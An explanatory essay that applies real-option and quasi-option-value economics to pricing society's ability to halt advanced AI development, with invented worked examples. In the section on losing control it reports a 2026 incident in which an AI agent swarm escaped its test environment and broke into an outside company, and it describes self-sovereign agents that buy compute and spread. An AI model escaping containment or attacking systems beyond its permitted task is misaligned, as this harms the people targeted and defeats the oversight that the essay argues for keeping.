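# What the ability to halt advanced AI development is worth

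## What it means to hold an option to halt

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Economists also use the idea outside finance, where a *real option* is the freedom to change course in a physical or social undertaking. A mining company has a real option if it can close a pit when the price of copper falls, and so does a government that has not yet dammed a valley and can still leave it alone.

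A society holds a real option as long as it can still stop companies from building more capable artificial intelligence (AI). This *halt option* is the ability, but not the obligation, to stop advanced AI development later. Advanced development means training systems more capable than any that exist now, and a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead it. Society as a whole holds the option, but economists usually picture the holder as a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who weighs the costs and benefits to everyone and is much more coherent than any real government.

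### A ticket with a refund

Suppose a traveller wants to fly to a meeting. The ticket costs $300, the meeting is worth $500 to her, and there is a one-in-five chance that the organisers will cancel it. Without a refund, her expected gain is 0.8 × 500 − 300 = $100. The airline then offers her the right to cancel for a full refund of the fare, for a nonrefundable charge of $40. She would then bear the fare only if the meeting goes ahead, so her expected gain before the charge would be 0.8 × (500 − 300) = $160. The right is worth $60 to her, so she should buy it for $40. Four times out of five she won't use it, but buying it is still a good decision, just as buying fire insurance is in a year without a fire.

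Cancelling the ticket is *exercising* the option, which for AI means actually halting. The $40 is a *carrying cost*, paid to keep the option available whether or not anyone uses it. For a halt, that would include inspectors, testing laboratories and the means to check what large data centres are doing. If the airline also deducted a fee from each refund, that fee would correspond to the *cost of halting*. This covers the costs of a successful halt, such as enforcement and the losses of firms that had built on continued progress, but not the AI benefits forgone.

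Take-off is the *irreversible step*, meaning a step that nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice, and after which halting no longer prevents the harm. The definition says "without unacceptable sacrifice" because few steps are strictly irreversible. For example, the traveller could charter a plane home.

Her $60 also depends on her hearing that the meeting is off before she boards, and on the airline paying when she asks. A halt option likewise needs a warning that comes in time and an order that is carried out.

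### Halting and being able to halt

People often conflate three questions when they argue about slowing AI: whether society should halt now; whether it should delay a particular step, such as publishing a certain model or handing AI research over to AI systems; and how much it should give up to remain able to halt later. Someone can consistently oppose a halt now, favour delaying one step, and support giving up a lot to keep the ability to halt.

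Whether to halt now, and for how long, depends on what each year of delay gains and loses. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, works through a simple version. People now alive face roughly a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. Even assuming that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This calculation assumes an ideal halt that starts, works and ends as ordered, and Carlsmith is far less sure about the halts that real governments could manage. He is more confident about "building the brakes", so that society can restrain AI if stronger evidence of danger arrives, and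 calls the case for doing so "quite strong".

Others go further in separating support for having the option from support for using it. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he wants people to work out now how to control the pace, because he expects governments to try to do so anyway and to pick bad mechanisms if nobody has prepared better ones. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. They oppose heavy regulation in the short term but want governments to start building the capacity to regulate now, since institutions take years to build. They argue that optimists and pessimists can agree on building that capacity even if they disagree about how to use it.

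Winter and Bullock also say that their programme would cost taxpayers money and burden AI companies only negligibly. That is plausible for the measures they list, such as reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers and government testing. It is less plausible for an option that could stop every frontier developer at once, including those in rival countries, so a programme with so small a burden may provide only a weak option to halt.

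In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories' companies "could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Each company does have the option to stop its own training runs at any time, but its competitors could continue. The signatories say that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier.

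The option to halt AI development is worth most to people who are unsure whether development is safe and expect to learn more. Someone certain that it is safe would never use the option, and someone certain that it is disastrous would halt today and have no need to keep the choice open. The ability to halt could also be dangerous in itself. A right to a refund cannot hurt the traveller, since she can always ignore it, but a government with the power to halt AI might use that power on a false alarm or for its own advantage. Carlsmith worries that many international schemes for restraint would concentrate power.

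### The calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at ten in the morning, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and, by evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked outside targets during a test. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that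 pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Much of the reply was still about halting. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days President Trump cast the push as a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The worry about China is serious, and Amodei shares part of it. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. That concern is relevant to how long a slowdown could last and whether a halt would work, but it does not show that the means of halting are worthless. Embedded evaluators are largely such a means, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing what the companies are doing.

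Critics also suspected the companies' motives. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026, republished from The Conversation) observes that a slowdown could stave off stricter laws, hold back smaller competitors and give overstretched laboratories time to recover their spending. These possible benefits to the companies are a good reason not to let them alone hold the option, but they have little bearing on what the option is worth to everyone else.

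### What a now-or-never calculation leaves out

Analysts usually judge a large project by its expected net benefit. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and recommend going ahead if the total is positive. This works well for a now-or-never decision but goes wrong when the decision-maker can learn something along the way and act on it.

Suppose the traveller's meeting now has a 50% chance of falling through. Without a refund, her expected gain is 0.5 × 500 − 300, a loss of $50, so she should stay at home. With the right to cancel, it is 0.5 × (500 − 300) − 40, a gain of $60, so she should book. The meeting is the same in both cases, so it is the right to cancel that makes booking worthwhile.

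When society has a working halt option, a now-or-never calculation makes continued AI development look worse than it is, because it includes harm that society would have averted after a warning. It also makes any step that would destroy the option look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of what is lost. Since a working halt option strengthens the case for continued development, AI enthusiasts also have reason to care about keeping it.

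Economists define the value of keeping an option open in two ways. *Quasi-option value* is the expected gain from being able to act on later information when an irreversible step has been postponed. *Real option value* is the gain from being able to choose when to act, compared with having to decide now or never. The two values can differ for the same decision. A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting, since the benefits of going ahead may be larger.

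*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) formally models this idea for a technology that a firm can scale up but never scale back. Holding the level down today "delivers the option value of halting tomorrow" if bad news arrives in between. If the news is good, some gains are lost to the delay.

The value of an option to halt depends on what researchers can learn during the halt. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the option to halt is worth more now than it was in 2023.

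### Steps after which a halt may not help

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, weakens a later halt. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or modify the model, and once strangers have downloaded copies, no authority can collect them all. Theft has the same effect. How much this weakens a halt depends on what the model can do and how much further others can improve it. A halt could not undo the release, but it could still prevent the training of the model's successors.

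*Losing control of a system.* This comes closest to a cliff. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covers this possibility. An order to stop training would not stop such agents. But an escape need not be final. The agents in the July incident got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An escape becomes irreversible if the agents survive every attempt to shut them down, and nobody knows how capable they must be to do that.

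Dependence on AI services can make it harder to halt AI development. A halt to the development of new models need not switch off the old ones, so a hospital that runs on today's AI could keep running. Dependence becomes an obstacle if the halt also restricts the use of existing systems, or if those systems need steady improvement to stay useful, as defences against cyberattack do. The disruption a halt would cause then grows gradually, with no clear point of no return, until no government would be willing to accept it.

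Carlsmith points out that authorities can monitor computing hardware far more easily than research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any hardware that escapes a halt can do more, so the same halt protects less each year, even if nobody takes a dramatic step.

Halting might also be hard to undo. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter. That is a guess about how investors would react, and halting a technology that already earns large revenues might go quite differently. If the guess is right, it is a reason to want strong evidence before halting, but not to give up the option.

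### What sets the price

The value of the halt option depends on six things:

- **The probability and size of the harm** that development would cause if nobody stopped it. A huge harm does not guarantee a valuable option, since it may already justify halting at once.
- **The benefits forgone** during a halt, among them medical advances and economic growth that arrive late or never.
- **The quality of warning.** This has two parts: the detection rate (*d*), which is the probability of a warning when development is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate (*f*), the probability of one when it is safe.
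- **Halt reliability** (*q*), the probability that a halt, once ordered, takes hold. If *q* is zero, even a perfect warning is worth nothing to the holder of the option.
- **The cost of halting** (*K*), which society pays only if it exercises the option successfully.
- **The carrying cost** (*c*), which it pays either way.

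## Quasi-option value and a worked price for a halt

Economists worked out how to price this kind of ability in the 1970s, while studying land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should allow development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Henry (1974) took up the same problem in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. People usually have a fair idea of what a dam or a farm will earn, but they know much less about what a wild valley will be worth in thirty years, after biologists have studied what lives there. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

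The key point is that the planner can learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counts himself among the generations of analysts who have ignored this and simply replaced each uncertain future benefit with an average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the mistake with a forest. Clearing the forest in the second period is worth 140 whatever it contains. Keeping it for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, but only 60 if it contains little of interest.

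Suppose the odds are even and the planner leaves the forest standing for now. If she had to decide today what to do with it in the second period, she would keep it, for an average of 190. If she can wait to decide, she will keep it if it proves valuable and clear it if not, for an average of 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value.

Arrow and Fisher thought of this amount as a tax. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will favor immediate development too strongly, and that a notional tax equal to the quasi-option value would correct the error. If development is profitable enough to cover the tax, the decision-maker should go ahead, even though the step is irreversible and better information is coming.

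The environmental economist Myrick Freeman had doubted that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related quasi-option value to the ordinary value of information. It is the value of information to a planner who has held back. If the planner has already flooded the valley, a report on its rare plants is worth nothing because it can no longer change the decision.

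### Learning, postponing, and now or never

Investment theory has a similar concept. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck valued a firm's freedom to put off building a factory. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares the two concepts in a model with two periods. In the first period, the planner either takes an irreversible step or holds back. If she holds back, she can still take the step in the second period, by which time she knows its true costs and benefits. Traeger needs four values:

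- *V(1)* is the value of taking the step now. Later information makes no difference to it, since the planner has no choice left to make.
- *Vˡ(0)* is the value of holding back when she expects to learn before choosing again.
- *Vᵖ(0)* is the value of holding back when she can take the step later but will learn nothing in the meantime.
- *Vⁿ(0)* is the value of never taking the step.

*Vˡ(0)* and *Vᵖ(0)* differ only in the order of two operations. For *Vˡ(0)*, the planner picks the best action for each possible state of the world and then averages the results. For *Vᵖ(0)*, she averages each action's results across the states and then picks the action with the best average. Picking separately for each state can never do worse, so *Vˡ(0)* − *Vᵖ(0)* is never negative.

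| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | *V(1) − Vⁿ(0)* | Gain from taking the step now instead of never |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | *Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)* | Gain from learning, given that the planner has held back |
| Simple option value (SOV) | *Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)* | Gain from being free to take the step later, without learning |
| Dixit-Pindyck value, or real option value | max{*V(1)*, *Vˡ(0)*} − max{*V(1)*, *Vⁿ(0)*} | Gain from choosing when to act, compared with now or never |

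The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead if NPV is above zero. Traeger's rule is stricter: take the irreversible step now only if

**NPV > QOV + SOV.**

The proof is that QOV and SOV add up to *Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0)*, so the rule amounts to checking whether *V(1)* is larger than *Vˡ(0)*. The rule must include the simple option value because a planner who declines a good project today can still carry it out next period, so she loses only the value forgone by waiting.

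When NPV is positive, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals QOV + SOV − NPV, or zero if that sum is negative. When NPV is negative, it equals QOV + SOV, because a planner facing a now-or-never choice would have refused. It is the quicker of the two concepts to use as a decision rule, since the planner should wait if it is positive and apply the usual rule if it is zero.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the difference with a factory from Dixit and Pindyck's book. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an NPV of 600. Committing today to build next year is worth 545. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773. QOV is therefore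 773 − 545, or about 227 before rounding, and SOV is 545. Their sum exceeds 600, so the firm should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, which is less than QOV because waiting means giving up a profitable investment today.

Economists took a while to agree that these two values are different. In his 1997 paper, Fisher tried to prove them equivalent. If he had been right, environmental economists could have used all the methods of financial option pricing. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the proof contained an error and that the two values are equal only in special cases.

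### A perfect halt

The following numbers are invented, and nobody should read them as an estimate of the real danger. Suppose that advanced AI development is dangerous with probability *p* = 0.1. If it is dangerous and nobody stops it, it causes a loss *L* of 500. Otherwise it is safe and brings a gain *B* of 100. A society that takes the irreversible step today gets whichever outcome is coming, which on average is worth

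0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

In the papers about land, holding back means leaving the land wild. Here it means continuing to develop AI while remaining able to stop, so it delays nothing. Suppose also that a warning always arrives when development is dangerous and never when it is safe, and that a halt always works and costs nothing. Society then halts and ends up with zero if development is dangerous, and collects the 100 if it is safe, for an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90.

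In Traeger's notation, *V(1)* is 40, *Vˡ(0)* is 90 and *Vⁿ(0)* is zero. *Vᵖ(0)* is 40, because a planner who learned nothing would go ahead in the second period anyway. So QOV is 90 − 40 = 50 and SOV is 40. The NPV of 40 is less than their sum of 90, so the planner should not take the irreversible step yet. The Dixit-Pindyck value is also 90 − 40 = 50. It equals QOV because waiting alone loses no value here, so SOV and NPV are equal and cancel.

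Adding the 50 to the 90 would count the same gain twice. Freeman later insisted, in a passage the OECD chapter quotes at length, that quasi-option value is the gain from making a decision in the right way, not an extra benefit alongside timber, recreation or medical progress. A planner who has worked out the best plan step by step has already included it.

The 50 is the expected harm that the halt prevents, 0.1 × 500. This calculation applies only while *p* is small enough that a planner without a halt option would still go ahead. Above that point, the planner would refuse to proceed, so the option is worth the expected benefits that it makes possible, (1 − *p*) × 100. With a perfect halt, QOV is the smaller of these two amounts. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* gives the general result that QOV equals the value of a put option (a right to sell) or a call option (a right to buy) on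 the same project, whichever is smaller.

| Probability of danger, *p* | Value of proceeding irrevocably | Quasi-option value of a perfect halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.3 | −80 | 70 |
| 0.5 | −200 | 50 |
| 0.9 | −440 | 10 |

The ability to halt is worth most when proceeding and refusing are equally attractive, and worth less as either becomes more attractive than the other. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% would disagree about whether to take the irreversible step without learning more, but they would value a perfect halt equally.

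Suppose holding back also delays the benefits, shrinking every later amount to 80% of its value. Then *Vˡ(0)* is 72 and *Vᵖ(0)* is 32, so QOV is 40 and SOV is 32. The planner should still hold back, since 72 is more than the NPV of 40, but the Dixit-Pindyck value drops to 32. If delay instead shrinks every later amount to 40%, QOV is 20 and SOV is 16. Their sum of 36 is less than the NPV, so the planner should take the step at once. QOV is still positive, though the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. With these numbers, holding back stops being worthwhile when delay removes more than five-ninths of the value.

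### When doing nothing is the irreversible step

The land model treats only one of the two choices as irreversible, so it can't represent the argument, sometimes made by critics of a halt, that stopping would also be hard to undo. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extend the model to such cases, using the example of polluted lakes. A lake that takes in too many nutrients fills with algae. Cleaning it up later may not bring the trout back, because less desirable species may have taken their place. Failing to act is therefore the irreversible choice, and an authority that wants to keep its choices open should build a treatment plant now. If it then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can let the pollution resume.

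Fisher and Hanemann also let information arrive gradually over several periods, and they generalise the option value. The planner compares how much later information would be worth if she acted now with how much it would be worth if she didn't. The difference is the correction she should apply to a calculation that ignores learning. It favours whichever choice leaves her better able to use what she learns, and it can be negative.

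This lets us value steps that are only partly irreversible. In the AI example, suppose a warning after the step would come too late for a halt but would still let society prepare, reducing the loss from 500 to 400. Information is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 even after the step. It is worth 50 before the step, so the premium for holding back is 40. If a halt were itself hard to reverse, information arriving during the halt would also lose some of its value, and the planner would want a more reliable warning before ordering a halt.

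### A halt that can fail

No real warning system or halt would be perfect. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *q* the probability that a halt takes hold once ordered, *K* the cost of a successful halt and *c* the carrying cost. Compared with proceeding irrevocably, the option is then worth

**price = *q*[*dpL* − *f*(1 − *p*)*B* − *K*(*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))] − *c*.**

Suppose a thousand societies are in this position, with *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *K* = 20, which are again invented values. Development is dangerous in 100 of them and safe in 900. Of the 100 in danger, 60 receive a warning and 40 continue unaware. Of the 900 safe societies, 90 receive a false alarm. So 150 societies order a halt, and it takes effect in half of them, 30 in danger and 45 safe.

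The 30 avoid a loss of 500 each, or 15,000 in total. This corresponds to *dpL* in the formula, the expected harm that warnings allow society to avert. The 45 give up a gain of 100 each, or 4,500 in total, without averting any harm. This corresponds to *f*(1 − *p*)*B*. All 75 incur the cost of halting, which totals 1,500 and corresponds to the term with *K*. The net gain is 9,000, or 9 for each of the thousand societies. The formula multiplies the bracket by *q* because a failed halt prevents no harm and, by assumption, gives up no benefits and costs nothing.

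An imperfect halt is therefore worth 9 before carrying costs, compared with 50 for a perfect one. Society should pay for inspectors and monitoring only if they cost less than 9.

Improving one part of the system at a time gives an idea of what matters:

| Change | Price before carrying cost |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 |
| Halting costs nothing (*K* = 0) | 10.5 |
| No false alarms (*f* = 0) | 14.4 |
| Every halt takes hold (*q* = 1) | 18.0 |
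| Every danger brings a warning (*d* = 1) | 18.6 |
| *q* = 1 and *d* = 1 together | 37.2 |

Reliable halts and reliable warnings make each other more valuable. Perfect detection adds 9.6 when half of all halts fail and 19.2 when every halt works. A government that spends heavily on testing laboratories but has no means of stopping anyone is wasting much of that money. *K* hardly matters at this level, since society incurs it in only 7.5% of cases.

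Two of the formula's assumptions are debatable. The first is that a halt after a false alarm is permanent, so society loses the whole benefit of 100. If people discovered the mistake and resumed development after losing only a quarter of the benefit, the price would rise from 9 to about 12.4. The second is that failed halts cause no losses. A halt that collapsed after six months would have disrupted firms and strained relations with other countries. If society incurred *K* whether or not the halt held, the price would drop to 7.5.

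A planner can use this price to judge an irreversible step. Suppose that publishing a powerful model would end society's ability to halt, but would bring benefits worth 12 that no reversible alternative could provide. A planner with a perfect halt should refuse, because she would lose 50 to gain 12, but a planner with the imperfect halt should publish. The less effective the halt, the less a planner loses by giving it up, so a government that neglects its ability to halt will find it harder to justify refusing such steps.

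The formula overstates the value of a halt when the danger is high enough that a sensible planner would refuse to proceed without one. With *p* = 0.2, proceeding irrevocably is worth −20, and the formula gives a price of 24 before carrying costs. But without the halt, the planner would refuse the project, which is worth zero. With the imperfect halt available, proceeding is worth −20 + 24 = 4, so the option is worth only 4 to her. She now goes ahead with a project she would otherwise have turned down.

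### When a warning is strong enough

After paying for the option, the planner still has to decide whether to use it when a warning comes. Of the 150 societies that received a warning, 60 were really in danger, so the probability of danger after a warning is 60/150, or 40%. The general formula is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). A warning quadruples the probability of danger from 10%, but is still more likely to be false than true.

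A successful halt then avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 500 = 200 and gives up an expected gain of 0.6 × 100 = 60. It is worth ordering if

200 − 60 > *K*,

which means that halting pays only if *K* is below 140. In the example *K* is 20, so the planner should halt, even though she will probably find out that there was no danger. If *K* were 150, she should ignore the warning, and the option would be worthless to her. The formula for the price would then give a negative number even before carrying costs, because it assumes that she halts after every warning. She isn't obliged to, so the expression in square brackets should never count as less than zero.

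Halt reliability does not appear in this condition. If failed attempts cost nothing, a planner who doubts that the order will hold loses nothing by trying. If she pays *K* whether or not the halt holds, she gets half of the 140 on average, so halting is worthwhile only if *K* is below 70. The carrying cost does not appear either, because she has already spent it when the warning arrives.

False alarms can make the option worthless even when the false-alarm rate, *f*, is well below the detection rate. If *f* rises from 0.1 to about 0.27, the probability of danger after a warning falls to 20%. Halting then avoids an expected loss of 100 and gives up an expected gain of 80, for a net benefit of 20, which is exactly the cost of the halt. At these stakes, the detector is not worth having, even though it catches 60% of dangers.

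The absence of a warning is also informative. Of the 850 societies that receive no warning, 40 are in danger, which is just under 5%. All 850 have reason to be more confident than before, though not to relax, and continuing is worth about 72 to them on average.

### What environmental studies have found

Theory about quasi-option value is much easier to find than measurements of it. Researchers have produced a handful of estimates for real places and disagree about whether the value is large.

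Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the option value of preserving the habitat of a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, and breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop if its habitat is not ploughed up first. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would yield any such benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would pay. Expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and the option value was $0.328 billion. They concluded that the land should stay wild unless the *immediate* benefits of developing it exceeded those of preserving it by more than the option value. The larger future benefits of development do not by themselves justify developing the land now, because a planner who waits can still collect them. Fisher and Hanemann say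 that much of the input was hypothetical, so the example illustrates the method more than it values the land.

Another approach is to ask people. In 2000, researchers at Iowa State University sent a survey to 900 households near Clear Lake, a polluted lake in Iowa, asking whether they would vote for a clean-up at a given cost. Some forms described the vote as the last chance, while others promised a second vote after one or five years of further research if the first failed. *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay* (Corrigan, 2001) found that people facing a last chance would pay $1,152 on average, and people who could wait would pay $665. Economists call this reduction a commitment cost, the discount people want in return for giving up the chance to learn more before they decide.

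The $487 gap is only narrowly statistically significant, and the margins around both averages are wide. One result also goes against the theory, which predicts a larger discount when people are less certain what they will get. Corrigan told some households that the water would end up clear to a depth of between 6 and 8 feet, and others between 2 and 12 feet, and found no significant difference of the predicted kind. He suggests that people may have been more unsure about how much they would enjoy a cleaner lake than about how clean it would become.

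*Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment* (Corrigan, Kling and Zhao, 2008) concludes that commitment costs "can be quite large". According to the OECD chapter, these costs came to more than 75% of average willingness to pay, in a sample of only 158 people. Residents of Sardinia also put a premium on cautious plans for a coastal wetland when researchers told them there was more to learn about it.

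These surveys show that ordinary people value being able to decide later, perhaps highly, but they do not measure what a planner would gain from waiting, which depends on how much there is to learn and how she could act on it. At Clear Lake, waiting also meant leaving the water dirty. Wanting to keep options open can count against a protective measure that is expensive and hard to reverse, and a halt to AI would require some measures like that.

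Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, came closer to the planner's problem. They calculated how much rainforest the country should keep when the future benefits of keeping it are uncertain but tend to rise. Uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation, but the result depended more on how fast the forest's benefits would grow and whether other countries would pay Costa Rica for the benefits they receive. Without such payments, more deforestation might even be justified. According to the OECD chapter, an earlier forest study had a similar result, but there is too little evidence to say whether this holds generally.

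The invented numbers for AI follow a similar pattern. If the probability of danger rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of proceeding irrevocably drops by 60, from 40 to −20. The imperfect halt is worth 9 before carrying costs at the lower probability and 4 at the higher one. A modest disagreement about how dangerous AI is therefore changes the value of proceeding by far more than a halt of that quality is worth. A perfect halt would be worth 50 at the lower probability and 80 at the higher, which is as large as anything else in the calculation.

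## The right to abandon in continuous time

In the examples so far, the planner gets one piece of news and has one moment to act on it. In reality, news about AI arrives every week and a government could order a halt at any time, so the planner must also decide how bad the outlook has to get before stopping makes sense. Economists who study investment answer this question with standard models in which time runs continuously and the holder of an option can use it at any moment.

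*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) gives a well-known early result on the right to start a project. It shows when a firm should pay for a project that it can never undo and whose value keeps changing. The 1982 working paper of the same title opens with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Like the planner with a valley or a forest, the government should build the canal only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Under reasonable assumptions, the benefits have to be twice the costs.

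McDonald and Siegel noticed that scrapping a project is the same problem in reverse. The owner gives up a project of uncertain value for a known scrap value. Their formula for this case matches the one the economist Robert Merton found in 1973 for a put option that never expires.

### A halt as a put option

Suppose an investor owns a share worth $100 and a put option that lets her sell it for $100. If the share falls to $40, she can still get $100 for it, and if it rises to $200, she ignores the put and keeps the gain.

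A society that can halt AI development is in a similar position. Its uncertain asset is the future in which development continues, which is worth *X* today. If it halts, it exchanges that future for a stopped state worth *A*, a gain of *A* − *X*. The seller of the investor's put must pay her, but nobody owes society *A*, which is only what society can secure for itself once it has stopped.

In the previous section, a halt left society with zero and a catastrophe was a loss of 500. That scale doesn't work here because *X* always stays above zero in the usual model. Zero now means a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. *X* and *A* each include everything society has, including what it would have without further AI.

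The usual model is *geometric Brownian motion*, which can be approximated by tossing a coin every second and moving *X* up or down by a tiny percentage each time. Siddiqui (2011), in a lecture at Aalto University, shows how these steps approach a continuous random path as they get smaller and more frequent. Because the steps are percentages, *X* can keep falling but never reaches zero. The *volatility*, σ, measures how widely *X* swings. At a volatility of 30%, *X* changes by less than about 30% in roughly two years out of three.

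The model also has an interest rate, *r*, and a *payout yield*, δ, which is the benefit society gets each year from continuing, as a share of *X*. Both are set to 5%, so the whole return comes from these yearly benefits, and *X* does not grow or shrink on average. *X* and *A* both start at 100, so a planner who had to choose today between continuing forever and stopping forever would be indifferent. As before, these numbers are invented.

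### Where to stop

Only *X* changes over time in this model, so the best plan is to continue while *X* is above some threshold and halt as soon as it falls to that threshold. In *Martingale Approach to Pricing Perpetual American Options*, Gerber and Shiu (1994) find the best threshold by calculating the value of each possible one.

Halting at some level *L* gains *A* − *L*, but the gain comes later, so the planner has to discount it. On average, a dollar paid when *X* first falls to *L* is worth (*X*/*L*)^β₂ today, where β₂ is the negative solution of

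**½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.**

The first two terms are the average growth rate of *X*ᵝ. When the equation holds, this rate equals the interest rate, so a power of *X* can serve as a discount factor. At a volatility of 30%, the equation becomes 0.045β(β − 1) = 0.05, with solutions β₁ = 5/3 and β₂ = −2/3.

| Halt when *X* falls to | Gain at that moment | Average discount factor | Value today |
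|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.86 | 17.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.71 | 28.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.54 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.34 | 27.4 |

A planner who halts at 80 gains little. One who holds out for 20 gains a lot, but so late that it is worth less today. The best threshold, X\*, and the value of the right to halt are

**X\* = β₂A / (β₂ − 1)**

**value = (A − X\*)(X/X\*)^β₂.**

With these numbers, the threshold is 40 and the right is worth 60 × 2.5^(−2/3), or about 32.6. A society that can halt therefore has 132.6, compared with 100 for one that has committed itself either way. All of the 32.6 is what *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calls time value, the part of an option's price that its holder would lose by using it immediately. That makes it a real option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense.

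Keeping the right to halt is worth more than using it while *X* is above the threshold of 40. If *X* has dropped to 60, for example, halting would gain 40 immediately, but the unused right is worth 45.8. *X* may recover, and if it keeps falling, society can still halt later. By halting at 60, the planner would lose the extra 5.8. This difference shrinks as *X* falls and disappears at 40.

All this assumes the halt works. If society has a single attempt, with a 50% chance of success and no penalty for failure, the right is worth half as much, about 16.3, and the threshold stays at 40.

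### More uncertainty, more patience

At a volatility of 15%, β₂ is −5/3. The threshold rises to 62.5 and the right is worth only 17.1.

The right is worth more when *X* is volatile because society keeps the gains when things go well and can limit its losses by halting when they go badly. Volatility also makes the planner more willing to wait, since *X* is more likely to recover from a large fall and a permanent halt gives up that chance. If *X* is 50, for example, she should halt when volatility is 15% but continue when it is 30%.

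Higher volatility makes her wait for worse news, but not necessarily for longer, because *X* also moves faster. At 30% volatility, *X* takes about 20 years on average to fall from 100 to the threshold of 40. At 15%, it takes about 42 years to fall from 100 to the threshold of 62.5. *X* is bound to reach the threshold eventually in this model, but only because of how percentages work (a 30% loss followed by a 30% gain turns 100 into 91), so this isn't a forecast about AI.

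In this model, greater uncertainty about advanced AI makes the ability to halt its development more valuable, but is also a reason not to halt yet. By contrast, people who stress how little anyone knows about advanced AI often conclude that society should slow down. The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that a halt is permanent and that trouble comes gradually.

The effect of volatility on the option's value also depends on how investors treat risk. McDonald and Siegel found that when investors are risk-averse and the project tends to do badly at the same time as the rest of the market, more volatility raises the return they demand. This lowers the option's value and can outweigh the increase that volatility usually brings.

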